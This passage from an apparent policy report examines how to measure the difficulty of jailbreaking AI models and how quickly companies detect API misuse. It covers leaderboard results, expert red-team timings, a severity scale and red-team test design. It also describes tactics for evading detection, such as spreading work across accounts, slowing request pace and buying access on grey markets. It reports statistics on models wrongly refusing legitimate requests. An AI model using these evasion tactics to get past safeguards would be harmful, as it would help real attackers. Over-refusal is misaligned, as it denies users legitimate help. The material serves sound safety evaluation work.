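Fixed lists of requests have a milder version of the problem, because many of the requests are variations on the same idea. If a model refuses one, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction. With 3,000 requests in groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the test provides about as much information as 880 independent requests, which raises the upper limit from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

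Automation weakens the link between the number of attempts and the effort they take. A program can make thousands of attempts overnight, so a model that takes 5,000 attempts to break may be well defended against people working by hand but not against people using a script.

Attempts are least independent when attackers share their results. If one person needs 10,000 tries to find a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next person may need only one try. If 999 others succeed with it on their first try, the average across all 1,000 people falls to about 11 tries. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes this sharing in a simulation of how misuse could develop. Attackers in the simulation progress at the slow rate the safeguards allow until someone releases a universal jailbreak. They then continue from where they were, at the rate they would have without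 safeguards.

The number of jailbreak attempts mostly measures how hard it is for the first attacker to get past the safeguards. How hard it is for other attackers depends on whether the first one shares the method and how soon the company blocks it.

### Attempts, hours, money and success rates

Testers could measure the difficulty of a jailbreak in several other ways.

| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
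|---|---|---|
| Attempts to success | How many chances does the company have to notice the attacker? | Automation makes attempts cheap |
| Expert hours | How much skilled work does a jailbreak take? | Depends heavily on who the testers are |
| Money spent | Who could afford to do it? | Prices change from year to year |
| Success rate at a fixed budget | How likely is an attacker with these resources to succeed? | Another budget may give a different ranking |

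These measures can easily disagree. Suppose a program breaks Model A after 20,000 tries at two cents each, and an expert spends two hours setting it up. Automated attacks don't work on Model B, but an expert breaks it in 60 tries that take an hour and a half each. If experts cost $200 an hour, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20,000 | 60 |
| Expert hours | 2 | 90 |
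| Approximate cost | $800 | $18,000 |

Model A is more than 300 times as hard to break as Model B when judged by attempts, but Model B is more than 20 times as hard when judged by cost. A government worried about a small terrorist group should give more weight to hours and money, because such a group would probably find it harder to get skilled people than to send API requests. A company that wants to know whether its monitoring has enough chances to catch an attacker should look at attempts. Model A's attacker sends 20,000 requests that might raise an alarm, while Model B's sends 60.

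Success rates depend on how many times an attacker can try each request. Suppose Model C answers 30% of harmful requests on the first try and never answers the rest, while Model D has a 0.1% chance of answering any harmful request on each try. With 100 tries per request, attackers succeed on 30% of requests to Model C and about 10% of requests to Model D. With 1,000 tries, the rate for Model C is still 30%, but the rate for Model D rises to 63%. Which model is safer therefore depends on how persistent the attacker is.

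Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model. They sent 100 harmful requests to an older open-weight model under 49 settings and collected 49 answers to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose under settings that made the answers more varied. A test with only one try per request would have missed most of that difference.

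Changing the number of answers allowed per request can reverse a comparison of attack methods too. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one method succeeded on 64% of requests when it could generate up to 25 answers for each, and another succeeded on 32% with a single answer. When both could generate up to five, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. The researchers also changed how the first method organised its search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

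For these reasons, Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of success against the number of tries. A second curve, of success against expert hours, would be just as useful for this indicator. Together, the two would let readers judge the risk from different kinds of attacker, which they can't do from a single average.

### Wrongful refusals

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on all these measures, but it would be useless. A company could also raise its count of attempts by blocking every question that mentions a virus, which would stop some attackers along with doctors, students and vaccine researchers. Each count should therefore appear beside the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses.

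Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, designed a test that measures both. Experts wrote 500 harmful requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, and paired each with a harmless request on a similar subject. The results for four models of the time, each out of 100, show why both scores are needed:

| Model | Risk score on harmful requests | Wrongful refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
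| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the four models, but it wrongly refused requests about four times as often as o1, whose risk score was only moderately higher. Which of the two made the better tradeoff depends on how much harm a successful jailbreak could do and how much legitimate users lose when the model refuses their requests.

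Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can affect many people, because legitimate requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If a model receives a million legitimate requests a day and wrongly refuses 1%, it turns away 10,000. The rate also depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. One pair in *FORTRESS* matches a request for instructions to make a nerve agent with one for instructions to make aspirin. A model could pass that pair and still refuse a hospital toxicologist who asks how to treat nerve agent poisoning. The harmless requests should include questions like the toxicologist's, because a company that tightens its filters is most likely to block those first.

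Stronger protection doesn't always make a model much less useful to legitimate users. Talokar and colleagues tested three defences on one model. Adding safety instructions cut the model's performance on harmful tasks by 37% on average, and on harmless ones by about 6%. One of the filters hardly affected harmless tasks, but in English it reduced performance on harmful ones by only 4%. That filter would look like the better defence if wrongful refusals were the only measure.

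## How hard have testers found it to break model safeguards?

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in California, ran jailbreak tests on the leading models of four American companies, using the same requests, attacks and definition of success for each. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models and none in the other two. The shared method makes these the most useful published figures for comparing companies.

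### The test of four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the team tried 1,500. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and radiological or nuclear threats. Half the requests asked for dangerous technical details without giving a reason, and half made the harmful purpose plain.

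Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three rounds. The first used eight requests from each domain, and a combination advanced if it got usable answers to at least four. The second used 24 new requests, and a combination again needed usable answers to at least half. In the last round, the remaining combinations were tested on all 72 requests, and any that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

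| | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Random combinations tried per universal jailbreak | 16 | 56 | more than about 330 | more than about 330 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |

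The third row shows the 1,000 random combinations divided by the number that worked. Where none worked, it uses the 3/*n* rule.

The tester's experience made a bigger difference than the choice between the two weaker models, Gemini and Grok. With random combinations, Gemini took an average of 56 tries, about 3.5 times as many as Grok. Nearly half of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Gemini, so someone with the same experience would need about two tries on average.

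A newer model wasn't always harder to break. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological attacks, ten of which had worked on Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, it was at least as easy to break as Grok 4.3.

### What the $278 measures

Press coverage gave $278 as the price of jailbreaking Gemini. FAR.AI calculated this average by dividing everything it spent on the random search by the 18 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $5,000.

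Since an attacker needs only one jailbreak, Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for somebody who tests combinations one at a time and stops when one works. The estimate has roughly this form:

cost ≈ price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried

This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. A combination that passes gets 103 requests in all, enough to be fairly sure that it really clears the 75% mark. The last term also allows for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten different tricks. The results are:

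| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | none found | none found |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by both methods, but the methods rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak by simple division. In the table above, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI succeeded. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea.

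The cost also depends on the attacker's procedure. Someone who skipped the quick check and ran the full test on every combination would pay about five to eleven times as much, or up to $6,200 for cyber help from Gemini.

FAR.AI gives the same lower limit of $14,200 wherever it found no universal jailbreak, including biology for Grok and Gemini, even though its formula uses each company's own prices. The figure is safer to read as the point where the test ran out than as a measurement of any one model. FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold compares this limit with Grok's $58, which comes from the other method. The gap is still very large when both figures come from the second method. The median cost across the five domains is then $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, so the limit is about 87 times Grok's cost and 36 times Gemini's.

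FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5, and the jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one domain. The announcement therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain tested.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they include only API charges, not the cost of opening new accounts after a ban. The random search tried 56 combinations per success, with 40 requests per combination in the first round, so it sent Gemini about 2,200 harmful requests for every universal jailbreak it found. A company that watched its accounts closely would have had many chances to notice these requests.

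### Why biology was harder

Gemini and Grok both did much better on biology than on the other four domains. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave says he thinks this is partly because companies started with biology and need roughly a year to get such safeguards ready for use. Biology also has a clearer line between safe and dangerous questions. In chemistry, by contrast, the weapons themselves appear in published treaties, and the sensitive part, how to manufacture them, overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial chemistry.

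If that is right, the two companies know how to build stronger safeguards and haven't yet extended them to the other domains. But part of the gap may come from the way FAR.AI scored the answers. An automatic judge decided which answers counted as successes, and FAR.AI's staff checked it against 600 answers they had read themselves. It wrongly passed only 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

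The judge missed 27% of successes on explosives. If it had missed that share for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would have scored below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. But FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for explosives in both models, so the judge must have missed a smaller share for some jailbreaks. Some biological jailbreaks may still have gone uncounted.

This problem is less of a concern for the zeros recorded for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because FAR.AI's staff also read 200 randomly chosen answers from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking the disputed ones.

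### Google DeepMind's reply

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that the company tests its models extensively and protects them with several layers of safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson credited Anthropic's result to sustained investment in safeguards.

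Shah is right that the count ignores severity. FAR.AI checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped an attacker. One group of researchers found that jailbreaking could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, though researchers at Anthropic more recently found that the newest models lose almost no accuracy when jailbroken.

His objection doesn't explain the gap between companies, because all four models faced the same requests and testers found no universal jailbreak for two of them. FAR.AI calls the result a minimum standard, since the attacks are widely available and other companies already use defences that stop them. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that its competitors have. FAR.AI doesn't claim that the test is comprehensive, and a model that passes may still be easy to break in some other way.

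The ranking also leaves out wrongful refusals. Gleave says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. We can't tell from one anecdote how common such refusals are, but the best models are probably harder to break partly because they also restrict legitimate users.

### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which is how human experts and the strongest automated tools work. The best figures on expert attackers come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for several leading companies.

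AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get the first model to answer questions about biological misuse, by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Getting the same result from the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which suggests that jailbreaks can produce useful answers.

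In May 2025, Anthropic first used its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a test that Anthropic reported in January 2026 ran for more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Testers found no universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones.

That is about 116 attempts an hour, or one every 31 seconds, so an "attempt" must be much smaller than a carefully prepared attack. The total hours are more informative, though they don't show how long any one tester spent trying.

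CNAS also gives AISI's results for two later models, which makes the following series:

| When reported | Model | Expert effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier of two leading models | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak for biology |
| December 2025 | Later of the two | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak for biology |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Within 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
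| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Hours | Jailbreak for single exchanges |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Days | Same jailbreak extended to longer work by AI agents |

How hard GPT-5.5 was to break depended heavily on the kind of attacker. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for it, but AISI had found one in an afternoon. If that took one expert charging $200 an hour, the labour cost at most $1,200, far less than the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as a lower limit for OpenAI's next model. That limit applies only to an attacker searching FAR.AI's set of combinations, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

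The order of the tests may also matter, since FAR.AI may have tested models after AISI had helped fix some of their weaknesses. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI tests safeguards, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team reports its findings to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and works with them on repairs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that a universal jailbreak had also got OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas AISI's testers took a few hours. They may be more skilled or have better tools, or Gleave and AISI may have different kinds of jailbreak in mind.

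### Is the effort rising?

The effort needed to jailbreak a model rose sharply between the two models that AISI compared in 2025. Since then, its reported times for a first jailbreak have stayed within hours. Safeguards may have stopped improving, but attackers' tools have also changed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to CNAS, the technique made jailbreaks easier to find again after a period in which companies had the advantage.

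Safeguards can therefore improve a lot while the time to break them barely changes. Suppose an expert took seven hours to break last year's model with last year's tools, and takes six hours to break this year's model with this year's tools. If the new tools would break the old model in one hour, the new safeguards take six times as long to break with the same tools, even though the published time has fallen. If instead last year's tools would break the new model in three hours, the safeguards have become weaker.

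AISI's published times don't show which is happening, because they come from different models and testing campaigns and may not all cover the same kind of misuse. To separate the two effects, testers would need to use their newest tools on both an older model and the new one. This is easy only while the company still runs the older model with its original safeguards.

FAR.AI ran one set of attacks on older and newer models. For Grok, the newer version was no safer overall. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models are safer than their earlier ones, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because testers found no universal jailbreak for either generation. Measuring progress by those two companies would require harder attacks, and FAR.AI plans to add adaptive ones in later editions.

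A government following this indicator needs two measurements of the effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. Testing with the best current tools shows what a capable attacker faces today, and repeating the test with a fixed set of tools shows whether the safeguards themselves have changed.

Evidence for large differences between companies and domains is much stronger than evidence for any trend. Using different methods, AISI and FAR.AI both found that simple, public techniques break some recent models but not others, and that biology is better defended than other domains. AISI attributes this mostly to how much work a company has done on its defences. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so there is little reason to expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable.

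These differences make an industry average misleading. An attacker who fails against one model can try another. If the second is nearly as capable, the effort needed to break it matters more than the effort needed to break the best-defended model. In July 2026, an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could have switched from Claude to Grok and found a working jailbreak for about the price of a restaurant meal.

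### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable models, was taken out of service because of a dispute over a single jailbreak. Anthropic had just released it as a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack skills. Within days, American officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks.

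Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and shut off access. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from the public altogether. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic called the discovery a potentially narrow jailbreak rather than a universal one, and objected that it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Both could have been right, since a credible partner can report a narrow jailbreak, and even a narrow jailbreak can be dangerous if it unlocks something serious enough.

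Nobody should have been surprised that a jailbreak existed, since Anthropic's own model card for Fable 5 described one that AISI had found within hours. Officials needed to know how much the new jailbreak let an attacker do and whether other people could find it. A count of attempts would have helped answer only the second question.

According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic announced on June 30 that it was bringing the model back. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also concluded from the episode that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks.

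Gleave has had the same problem when reporting jailbreaks. He recalls that his team considered one universal jailbreak severe, but the developer dismissed it as "not on our roadmap", while another developer treated the same kind of output as a top priority.

### A scale for severity

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) through 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high) to 4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. The level depends on four criteria:

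| Criterion | What it asks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No further | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target and attack does it work on? | A single software flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns a known jailbreak into a real attack? | A lot of skilled human work | Very little, because the model does most of it |
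| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Assessors add the scores for the four criteria to get a provisional level. They may raise this level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated 0 whatever its other scores.

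The criteria make Shah's objection to the leaderboard more precise. Many of FAR.AI's jailbreaks would probably score high on discoverability because they combine public techniques. Those that worked across many cyber requests would also score high on breadth. But FAR.AI didn't measure how far the answers would take an attacker beyond existing tools, so nobody could assign levels on this scale to its 249 Gemini jailbreaks, which might range from 0 to critical.

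The number of attempts a tester needs matters mainly for discoverability, one of the four criteria. A jailbreak that takes 50,000 attempts to find could still be critical if it lets an attacker do something no other tool allows.

An agreed scale might have shortened the argument over Fable 5 but could not have settled it. Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as narrow implies a low score for breadth. Scoring capability gain would have required someone to reproduce the jailbreak and compare its output with what other tools could do, and Anthropic complained that it had seen nothing in writing. CNAS recommends that government experts reproduce reported jailbreaks before judging them.

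CNAS also proposes its own four criteria. Three roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Depth is worth recording separately because, in AISI's work on Fable 5, it took days to get from a jailbreak that worked for a single exchange to one that worked for an extended agent task. Anthropic's draft covers some of this less directly, under ease of weaponization.

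The draft applies only to cyberattacks and would need changes to cover biological weapons. Its capability criterion gives most weight to jailbreaks that help experts. But a terrorist group with no trained biologist could gain more from a jailbreak that brings a novice up to the level of a competent student than from one that saves a professor time.

A jailbreak's severity also depends on when someone measures it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have given attackers something no other tool offered. The same jailbreak today would rate 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A company could therefore report fewer severe jailbreaks each year without improving its safeguards, because other tools had come to match what its model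 can do. Anyone who publishes a yearly count of severe jailbreaks should name the tools the assessors used for comparison and rescore a few of the previous year's cases to show how far the baseline has moved.

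## How could a red team time the detection of API misuse?

An attacker with a working jailbreak still has to avoid detection. A red team can time how long the attacker goes undetected, but the result can vary more than a thousandfold depending on when the team starts and stops the clock.

Here is an invented record of one test account, whose user wants help writing malware:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
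| Monday 09:00 | The tester sends the first harmful request, and the model refuses |
| Monday 11:00 | A jailbreak works, and the tester gets the first useful answer |
| Monday 11:05 | An automatic monitor flags the account |
| Wednesday 11:05 | An employee reads the conversation and confirms the misuse |
| Wednesday 17:00 | The company cuts off the account |
| Friday 17:00 | The company finds and closes two other accounts that the tester opened |

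The company could report five minutes by counting from the first useful answer to the automatic flag, while a critic could report 104 hours by counting from the first harmful request to the closing of the last account. The detection time is 2 hours and 5 minutes when counted from the first act of misuse to the first correct alarm. The time to containment is 56 hours for the first account.

For most of those 56 hours, the account had been flagged but nobody had read the flag, and the tester could keep collecting answers. Publishing the time of every event would show which step was slow, and therefore whether a company needs better monitors to flag accounts sooner or more reviewers to read the flags.

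*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that monitoring has to include a response as well as detection. The response can fail even when detection works. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI employees reviewed a flagged account and the company decided not to report its user to the police.

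### Setting up the test

The testers would open ordinary accounts and pose as customers. Two or three people at the company, none of them on the monitoring team, would approve the test and keep the list of accounts. They could stop the test but would not tell the monitoring team which accounts were involved or when the misuse would begin.

Staff could know that tests take place during the year but not in which week, since knowing the week would probably make them watch more closely than usual. They might also dismiss a real attacker as a tester, so they should treat every case as real, and the coordinators should step in only after staff have decided what to do. The test would be harder to spot if the red team started its accounts on different days over several months.

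Each tester would follow a written scenario. One might open an account and send harmful requests within the hour, while another might behave normally for two months first. A third might split a project among several accounts that share a payment card, to test whether the company links them. The scenarios should also vary in pace, because someone who asks three careful questions a day is harder to notice than someone who asks 300.

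The requests need harmless stand-ins for real weapons, and every choice has a drawback:

- Testers could ask about an invented toxin. But the company's filters wouldn't recognise it unless somebody added it to the list of forbidden subjects, which might give the test away.
- They could ask for malware that has been public for years and run it only on isolated computers. This should set off the usual monitors with little added danger, but it tests only the defences against cyberattacks.
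- They could ask truly dangerous questions while the coordinators replace the answers with dummy text. This gives a realistic test of the filters on requests, but not of the filters on answers.

The testers would record when they sent each request and whether the answer was useful. The company would supply the times of flags, reviews and bans from its logs, and the coordinators would combine the two records afterwards. The logs are essential because a customer can see a refusal, a warning or a closed account but not an internal flag. Without the company's help, outsiders could therefore measure containment but not detection.

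A ban also doesn't prove that the company detected the misuse. The company might close an account because a payment failed or because the customer appeared to be in a blocked country. The coordinators should record the reason for each ban and count the ban as a detection only if staff or software identified the misuse.

The exercise also needs innocent accounts for comparison, because otherwise a company could get a short detection time by flagging almost everyone. For each tester who pretends to build a weapon, another could pose as a vaccine researcher, using an account of the same age and the same payment method.

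Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots. They also suggest giving testers an advantage, since a real attacker may try much harder. The testers could know exactly how the safeguards work, or the company could loosen the thresholds at which its safeguards act. Extra knowledge is the better advantage for a timed test, because looser thresholds would change the detection time being measured.

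Testers also need a reason to try hard. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and choosing people who own no shares in the company. For a timed test, the bonus should depend on how many useful answers the tester gets before losing access, because a bonus for avoiding a ban would reward a tester who did nothing suspicious.

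### Permission and safety

Testers would need written permission before opening any accounts. In *Quoting Knight Columbia on the Need for Safe Harbor*, Boucher (2024) quotes a warning that the terms of service of popular models often prohibit research on their weaknesses. Companies can suspend the accounts of researchers who break these terms, or sue them. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

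The permission should name the testers, the dates and the kinds of request they may make, and protect the testers from legal action if they keep to its terms. It should forbid attacks on other people's computers. It should require testers to stop, and to secure what they have, if the model gives them something dangerous that they didn't expect.

The test also needs a plan for police involvement, because some companies may report the worst cases to the authorities and a convincing tester could face a real investigation. The coordinators could let staff prepare the report, then record the time and stop the report before it leaves the company.

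Some methods, such as opening an account with a forged passport, are illegal even for authorised testers. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate how long these methods would take a criminal.

### What outsiders have tested so far

No company or outside group appears to have published a live test that timed how long a red team's accounts lasted. The closest published work tests other parts of the system.

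Steel and colleagues at McGill University opened new accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI and had an automated attacker hold 420 conversations through the companies' apps and APIs. In 145 of them, or 35%, the chatbot eventually produced the harmful content in full. The study tested live products but did not measure how soon anyone noticed the accounts.

The researchers also reached the APIs through OpenRouter, a broker that passes customers' requests to many models. A company that receives requests from a broker may not know which of the broker's customers sent them. A timed test through a broker would therefore measure the broker's monitoring as well as the company's.

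The consumer group PIRG tested OpenAI's application process for developers and looked into whether a ban had worked. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI had banned FoloToy, which makes an AI teddy bear, but FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI told PIRG that the ban was still in force. PIRG couldn't tell whether FoloToy was lying or had opened a new account under another name. A red team would know whether its own banned testers had got back in.

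### Why the average misleads

Some test accounts will still be running when the exercise ends. For example, a red team might run 20 accounts for up to 30 days each. The company might detect 14 of them, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20, 30, 48, 72 and 120 hours, and never detect the other six.

The average for the 14 detected accounts is 23.5 hours. If the company closed each account as soon as it detected the misuse, it would meet the one-day threshold in the informal proposal for APIs. But nearly a third of the attackers could misuse the API undetected for a whole month.

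The average detection time can also rise when monitoring improves and fall when it gets worse. The next table compares this result with two possible results a year later. In one, the company also catches the six accounts it missed the first time, after ten days each. In the other, it misses those six again, along with the five it was slowest to detect the first time.

| | Average of detected accounts | Median of all accounts | Slowest tenth | Never detected |
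|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 23.5 hours | 25 hours | More than 30 days | 30% |
| Monitoring improves | 88 hours | 25 hours | 10 days | 0% |
| Monitoring gets worse | 4.3 hours | More than 30 days | More than 30 days | 55% |

The average nearly quadruples when the company catches everyone, and falls by more than four-fifths when it misses over half. The other three columns don't have this problem, because they include the accounts the company missed. The median shows how long a typical attacker lasts, and the slowest tenth shows how long the most successful do. The share never detected should always appear with the length of the test, since a company that misses an account for 30 days might still find it on day 40.

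Twenty accounts are too few for a precise result. With six of 20 undetected, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. Even if the company caught all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of similar attackers. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. These figures, like those for jailbreak attempts, mean much less if all the testers use the same trick.

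### Is one day fast enough?

The harm an attacker can do depends on how much useful help they get before losing access. If a project needs 200 useful answers and an account yields 40 a day, a company that bans each account after one day forces the attacker to use five accounts. More generally:

accounts needed = answers needed ÷ (answers per day × days before the ban)

The result is rounded up. For the same project, with answers arriving at a steady rate:

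| Time before the ban | Useful answers per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5 | 40 |
| 12 hours | 20 | 10 |
| 1 day | 40 | 5 |
| 2 days | 80 | 3 |
| 5 days | 200 | 1 |

Whether five accounts are a serious obstacle depends on how hard they are to get. If replacing a banned account takes two hours, four replacements add only eight hours to a five-day project. If each replacement takes three days, the project takes 17 days.

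Identity checks can make accounts harder to replace. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced it would require a government document and a live selfie for some new accounts. It also describes a large Chinese-language grey market in access to models, so some attackers could avoid such checks by buying access there.

An attacker who can get five accounts in advance could run them all at once and produce the 200 answers in a single day, before the company banned any of them. Banning each account after a day would then cause no delay, and the attacker would finish four days sooner than with a single account.

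Linking related accounts is the main defence against an attacker who uses several at once. If the company catches one of five accounts after 12 hours and closes the other four with it, the attacker has 100 answers instead of 200. A timed test should therefore include scenarios with several accounts and report how long the company takes to close the last one.

The one-day threshold came with a warning that state actors would probably find it easy to get five accounts. One day is too slow against them unless the company also links accounts quickly. The threshold makes more sense for a person working alone who can't easily open a second account. Even a ban after two days would then stop this project at 80 answers.

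Attackers can also slow down to avoid attention. Someone caught after taking ten useful answers over ten days has a longer detection time than someone caught after taking 40 in one day, but has got less out of the model. The results should include both the detection time and the number of useful answers each tester got before losing access.

### Harms that need only a few answers

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an essay on how a company could prevent misuse of its API, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumes that a bioterrorist would need at least hundreds of requests. The argument relies on this assumption because each request gives even a weak monitor another chance to catch the attacker. The overall chance of catching them therefore grows with each request, just as the chance of a jailbreak grows with each try.

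In his example, the monitor catches only 5% of harmful requests and the attacker needs 100. The chance of catching the attacker before the last request is 99.4%. That chance falls quickly if the project needs less help:

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Greenblatt acknowledges that one to 30 requests might be enough if a model occasionally gave extremely good answers. He doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much, but accepts that his argument could depend on it. One reply to the essay argues that, as models become better than human experts, a handful of answers could be dangerous.

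If a single answer gives an attacker all the help they need, even a ban one minute later comes too late, so the company has to block the answer before the attacker sees it. Detection could still help if the attacker then needed weeks in a laboratory, because the police might arrive first. It would help far less if the attacker could strike at once.

These figures treat each request as a separate chance to catch the attacker, but an attacker who finds a way past the monitor may be able to use it every time. In an extreme case, 5% of attackers might use methods that the monitor always catches, and the other 95% methods that it never catches. The monitor would still catch 5% of requests overall, but the chance of catching an attacker would stay at 5% however many requests they made.

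Greenblatt would test the system by asking several red teams to make about 50 varied requests for help with bioterrorism. The company would pass only if the teams were very likely to be caught. The test would reveal repeated use of the same gap in detection, which the calculation can't.

Slow human review can also cancel the benefit of a monitor. If each request has a 5% chance of being flagged, the first flag comes on the 20th request on average. If an attacker gets 40 answers a day and the flag waits two days for review, they will have about 100 answers by the time anyone reads it, which is enough to finish the project in Greenblatt's example.

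Cybercrime may leave more room for mistakes. Greenblatt suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might require stopping criminals from making more than about 100,000 requests. If each account were banned after a day, criminals making 40 requests a day from each would need 2,500 accounts. But hackers can automate their work, and at 10,000 requests a day they would need only ten accounts.

### From bans to an estimate of risk

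Clymer and colleagues modeled how much bans and other safeguards reduce the risk of misuse. Their example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, covers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It models safeguards as delays, which may persuade some of these attackers to give up.

In the main test, the company doesn't close the red team's accounts, because testers who kept losing them would have less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their results. A second red team separately works out how much time to add by looking for ways past the identity checks.

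The model then compares an attacker's progress with and without safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

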